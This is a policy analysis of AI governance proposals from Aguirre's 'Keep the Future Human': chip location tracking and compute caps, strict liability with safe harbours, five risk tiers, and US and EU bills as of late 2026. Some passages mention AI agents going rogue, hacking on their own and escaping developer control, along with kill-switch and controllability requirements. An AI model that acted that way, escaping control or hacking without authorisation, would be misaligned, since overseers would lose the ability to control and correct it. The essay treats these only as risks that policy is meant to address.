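MIRI's training limit is a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, so the treaty would stop developers from training new models on the scale of those already in use. Carlsmith points out that each chip that escapes control becomes more useful as algorithms improve. Appendix B can only offset this by lowering the caps. MIRI's treaty would also slow the improvement by restricting research, but governments would then have to monitor what researchers work on, which is much harder than tracking chips.

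### What existed by late 2026

Of the five functions, location checks were closest to deployment. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in (*Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*).

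Estimates of the cost of verifying chips' locations differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts a software-only system at less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and recommends physical inspections to follow up leads. It concludes that location checks would help to enforce export controls but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It also calls for a certified third party to run the system, to avoid conflicts of interest, which counts against Aguirre's default of making the seller the governor. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that tracking doesn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips.

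The main US bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. A House committee passed a version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wrote in mid-November that Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism of its choice on exported chips, such as location checks or inspections. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so owners could move hardware before inspectors arrived.

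Even if the bill passes, it will provide little of what Appendix B needs. It applies to exports, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's capacity is. It also states that nothing in it requires a kill switch or geofencing, as its supporters stress in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Appendix B needs a kind of kill switch, because it relies on a governor being able to withhold permission.

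Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that comes much closer to Aguirre's second stage. It would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips and a check of that licence before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November, Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) reported that the department had issued an interim rule to close a loophole in its chip controls. Betz's *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also facing questions from Congress about export controls.

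Nvidia publicly rejects backdoors, kill switches and spyware in its chips, and it has not endorsed the Chip Security Act. Its trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on this.

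China has objected to the idea of American control over its chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for location tracking. China proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation the same month but does not appear to have endorsed caps on computation. Using chip controls to enforce export restrictions against China may make China less willing to accept similar controls under a treaty.

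In October 2026, several speakers at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, suggested limiting how intelligent future systems may become. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reports that they offered few details. He suggests that such limits might restrict the computation available to a system or the number of copies it may run. But he writes that enforcing them would require capabilities that don't exist yet, that no single company or country could impose them, and that the US government actively opposed them. Appendix B's first stage needs no new hardware, but it depends on a request from the US government.

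## Strict liability, safe harbours and risk tiers

*Keep the Future Human* proposes two measures aimed at AGI, liability (Appendix C) and tiered safety regulation (Appendix D). A single country could adopt both by itself, whereas chip controls and a treaty would take years.

### Liability without fault

In the United States, people harmed by a company usually have to prove fault, meaning the company failed to take reasonable care. Appendix C would drop this requirement for AGI. Building or operating AGI would legally be an "abnormally dangerous" activity, and the companies responsible would owe compensation for any harm it caused, however careful they had been. Liability would also be joint and several, so a claimant could, for example, collect the whole sum from the company that hosts a model and leave the host to recover a share from the developer. End users would be exempt.

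Executives and board members would be personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. The law would also specify when a judge may order a company to stop developing a system that poses a high risk to the public.

A developer would return to ordinary fault-based liability by meeting any one of five conditions, which Aguirre calls safe harbours:

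- **Low compute.** The model stays below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, so at most 10^26 FLOP of training and 10^19 FLOP/s in operation.
- **Weak.** It performs below human expert level, roughly, at its intended tasks.
- **Narrow.** It has a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.
- **Passive.** It can do very little without direct human control, even after modest modification.
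- **Shown to be safe.** The developer can prove that it is safe, secure and controllable, or a risk analysis finds a negligible level of expected harm.

A developer only has to supply credible estimates to claim low compute. For each of the other four conditions, it has to write a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system meets the condition. An agency, or an auditor the agency has credentialed, then has to approve the safety case.

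The low-compute safe harbour is now too broad. Anthropic could exempt most of its 2026 Claude models from strict liability by filing a compute estimate, however autonomous the models were, unless Appendix A's wider count of compute put them over the threshold. Appendix C allows a lower threshold, and legislators would now need to set one.

### Why Aguirre wants liability first

Aguirre thinks fault-based claims would fail because nobody fully understands how these systems work and many companies may have helped build one. A claimant would struggle to show what went wrong and who was to blame. He also expects lawsuits to take years and to end in fines too small to matter to the largest companies. Under strict, joint and several liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove fault or divide the blame among companies. But lawsuits would be no faster, and the claimant would still have to prove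 that the AI system caused the harm.

*Keep the Future Human* proposes introducing liability before regulation, arguing that liability is quicker. The EU AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Developers are already liable for damage they cause, and legislators could increase that liability without waiting for detailed technical standards. Once regulation was in place, complying with it would become the safe harbour.

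### Would a court call AGI abnormally dangerous?

American courts already apply strict liability to some activities, such as blasting. Many courts decide whether an activity qualifies using six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law. A judge weighs the factors together, and an activity need not satisfy all of them.

| Factor | How it applies to AGI |
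|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Disputed, because estimates of the risk vary enormously |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Strongly favours the label |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Favours it if Aguirre is right that nobody could control AGI |
| The activity is uncommon | Few companies build such systems, but a great many people use AI |
| The activity does not suit its location | Hardly relevant, because software can do harm far from its data centre |
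| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Disputed, because the possible benefits are also very large |

The newer *Restatement (Third)* keeps two tests: the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

Reasonable care is likely to be the hardest point. Aguirre's precedent is the transport of hazardous materials, for which US law has often imposed strict liability. But in 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a company that had shipped a toxic, flammable chemical by rail through the Chicago area. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful handling could have prevented the leak, so ordinary negligence law was enough. An AI developer could similarly argue that negligence law is enough because better testing would have prevented an accident.

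Appendix C avoids this argument by having legislators apply the label in advance. It also reverses the burden of proof. A developer that thinks care can make its system safe must show this in a safety case, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit the claimant would have to show that care was not enough.

### A company cannot pay more than it owns

The main objection to relying on liability is that the worst harms would bankrupt any defendant. A 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm is an expected harm of $100 billion. But a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. If it could halve the risk by spending $5 billion, the expected harm would fall by $50 billion but the company's expected loss would fall by only $500 million, so liability alone would give it no reason to spend the money.

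Joint and several liability helps if a much richer company hosts the model. A host worth $3 trillion would expect to pay $30 billion. This liability also gives rich companies a reason to leave the riskiest work to small ones with little to lose.

Personal liability is one reply, since the threat of prison doesn't depend on a company's wealth. But Appendix C applies it only to gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which again requires proof of fault. Executives who took a large but carefully documented risk might face no personal penalty.

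Compulsory insurance, which Appendix C does not include, would make developers pay regular premiums against a remote risk and would give insurers a reason to inspect them. But insurers can also run out of money. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together cover about $16 billion per accident, or roughly a six-hundredth of a $10 trillion loss.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed punitive damages for near misses. When an AI system causes a modest harm and the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add damages for the risk of that catastrophe. Suppose the conduct has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $100 million, and a 1 percent chance of causing a small accident. Punitive damages of $10 billion per accident would make the company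 pay for the whole risk, and a company worth $100 billion could afford them. If the disaster had a 1 percent chance and the accident a 10 percent chance, the damages would have to be about $1 trillion, which the company could not pay.

Weil's approach therefore suits small risks of catastrophe better than large ones. It also depends on near misses, which a system that behaved well until it could do great damage might not produce. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so a $10 billion punitive award for a modest loss would face a serious challenge.

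Aguirre largely accepts the objection. He writes in *Keep the Future Human* that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks, and that AI needs regulators with real power, as aviation and medicine have. Until those regulators exist, he relies on deterrence and on judges' power to order a halt.

### Leaving it to the common law

Some people would rather leave AI to existing law. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general rules on injury, contract and crime have coped with new technologies since the printing press, and that judges can extend them case by case. He thinks that legislators tend to act out of fear and without the knowledge they need, that large companies end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them, and that agencies then find those rules hard to update.

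The Trump administration also favours existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that it would work better than new rules, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents address who pays for a rogue agent's actions or how careful a developer has to be. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an AI agent acting on its own. In Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), Weil warns that no one might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

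Judges could close such gaps and even declare AGI abnormally dangerous without a new statute. But they can develop the law only when cases reach them, usually after someone has been harmed. Dickinson's approach is reasonable for frequent, fairly small accidents, but it offers much less protection against a disaster so severe that it must not happen even once.

### The five tiers

Appendix D sorts systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence:

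| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees such a limit, plus requirements that include controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove and alignment with human values |
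| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence and GPT-4 only in generality, so both belong in RT-1. A self-driving car is in RT-1 because of its autonomy, but one that drives as well as an expert also counts as strong in intelligence and moves up to RT-2.

The criteria can give odd results. Appendix D rates MuZero, a 2019 Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in RT-2, one tier above GPT-4. Aguirre suggests moving some systems to higher tiers because of their use, such as a narrow expert system for virology.

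A leading software agent of 2026 almost certainly falls in RT-3. It is at least as general as GPT-4. Appendix D already counts o3 as strong in intelligence, and the newest models score far higher. On autonomy, Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. An agent whose customers approve each step can still count as autonomous, because the definition includes systems that users can easily make work without significant oversight. With many agents, that takes only a change of settings.

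So a company would need approval before training a successor to such an agent, and could not release it without guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm. No developer can yet give that guarantee, so a strict regulator would keep the leading agents off the market. Aguirre might accept this, since he hopes companies will not build full AGI until they can make it trustworthy. Models with freely downloadable weights could hardly qualify, because anyone with a copy could remove the kill switch. Aguirre refuses to exempt them.

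The tiers also fit poorly with the liability rules. An agent trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could need approval as an RT-3 system and still avoid strict liability through the low-compute safe harbour. Another problem is that approval before training depends on properties that a developer can measure only afterwards. Regulators could presume that the successor to an RT-3 system belongs in RT-3, but they might not identify the first such system in advance.

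### Liability law in December 2026

The closest parallel to Appendix C is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. When several companies are liable, each can owe the full amount. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

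The directive covers individuals' claims for injury, damaged property and lost data, so companies can't claim under it. It also normally excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could help the makers of unpredictable systems defend themselves. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

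U.S. senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers do. The bill covers all kinds of AI systems and would make developers strictly liable for harm from an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if they had taken all possible care. It would count unexpected skills and behaviours as part of a product's design and stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. But a claimant would still have to show a defect, whereas Appendix C requires only harm. Companies that share liability would each be responsible only for the portion of the harm they caused, and executives would face no special liability.

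Two proposals from autumn 2026 respond to incidents with AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want developers and operators to be civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, so this is still a fault standard. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is closer to Aguirre's plan. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

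### The power to block a model

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires approval before training or release. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Aguirre objects that the Act can prevent the deployment of AGI in Europe but not its development, and that it exempts military AI.

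Congress is considering stronger federal powers. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, grew out of a June 2026 draft that would require developers to publish and follow safety plans and submit to outside audits. Developers that failed to comply would face civil penalties and court orders, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.

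The bill that Anthropic circulated, which Politico published in October 2026, sets a much higher bar. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, but they could certify themselves and be paid by the developers.

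Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. In Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the judge would not have to consider the harm of allowing the release. The bill would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, so Calvin thinks it could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Hashim credits the bill with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and automated AI research. Anthropic has since promised to revise the wording on state laws.

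RT-3 requires a developer to persuade a regulator before training or releasing a model. Anthropic's bill lets the developer go ahead without approval, and the government would have to persuade a judge in time to stop a release. The government could block only release and use, not training, and a model that doesn't exist yet could hardly pose an imminent risk anyway. A judge would also have to decide whether a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster counts as imminent.

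Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further a month later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training is the main one that RT-3 includes and Anthropic's bill lacks. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and his proposed wait would end after a set period, whereas RT-3 would make a company wait until the regulator approved its plan.
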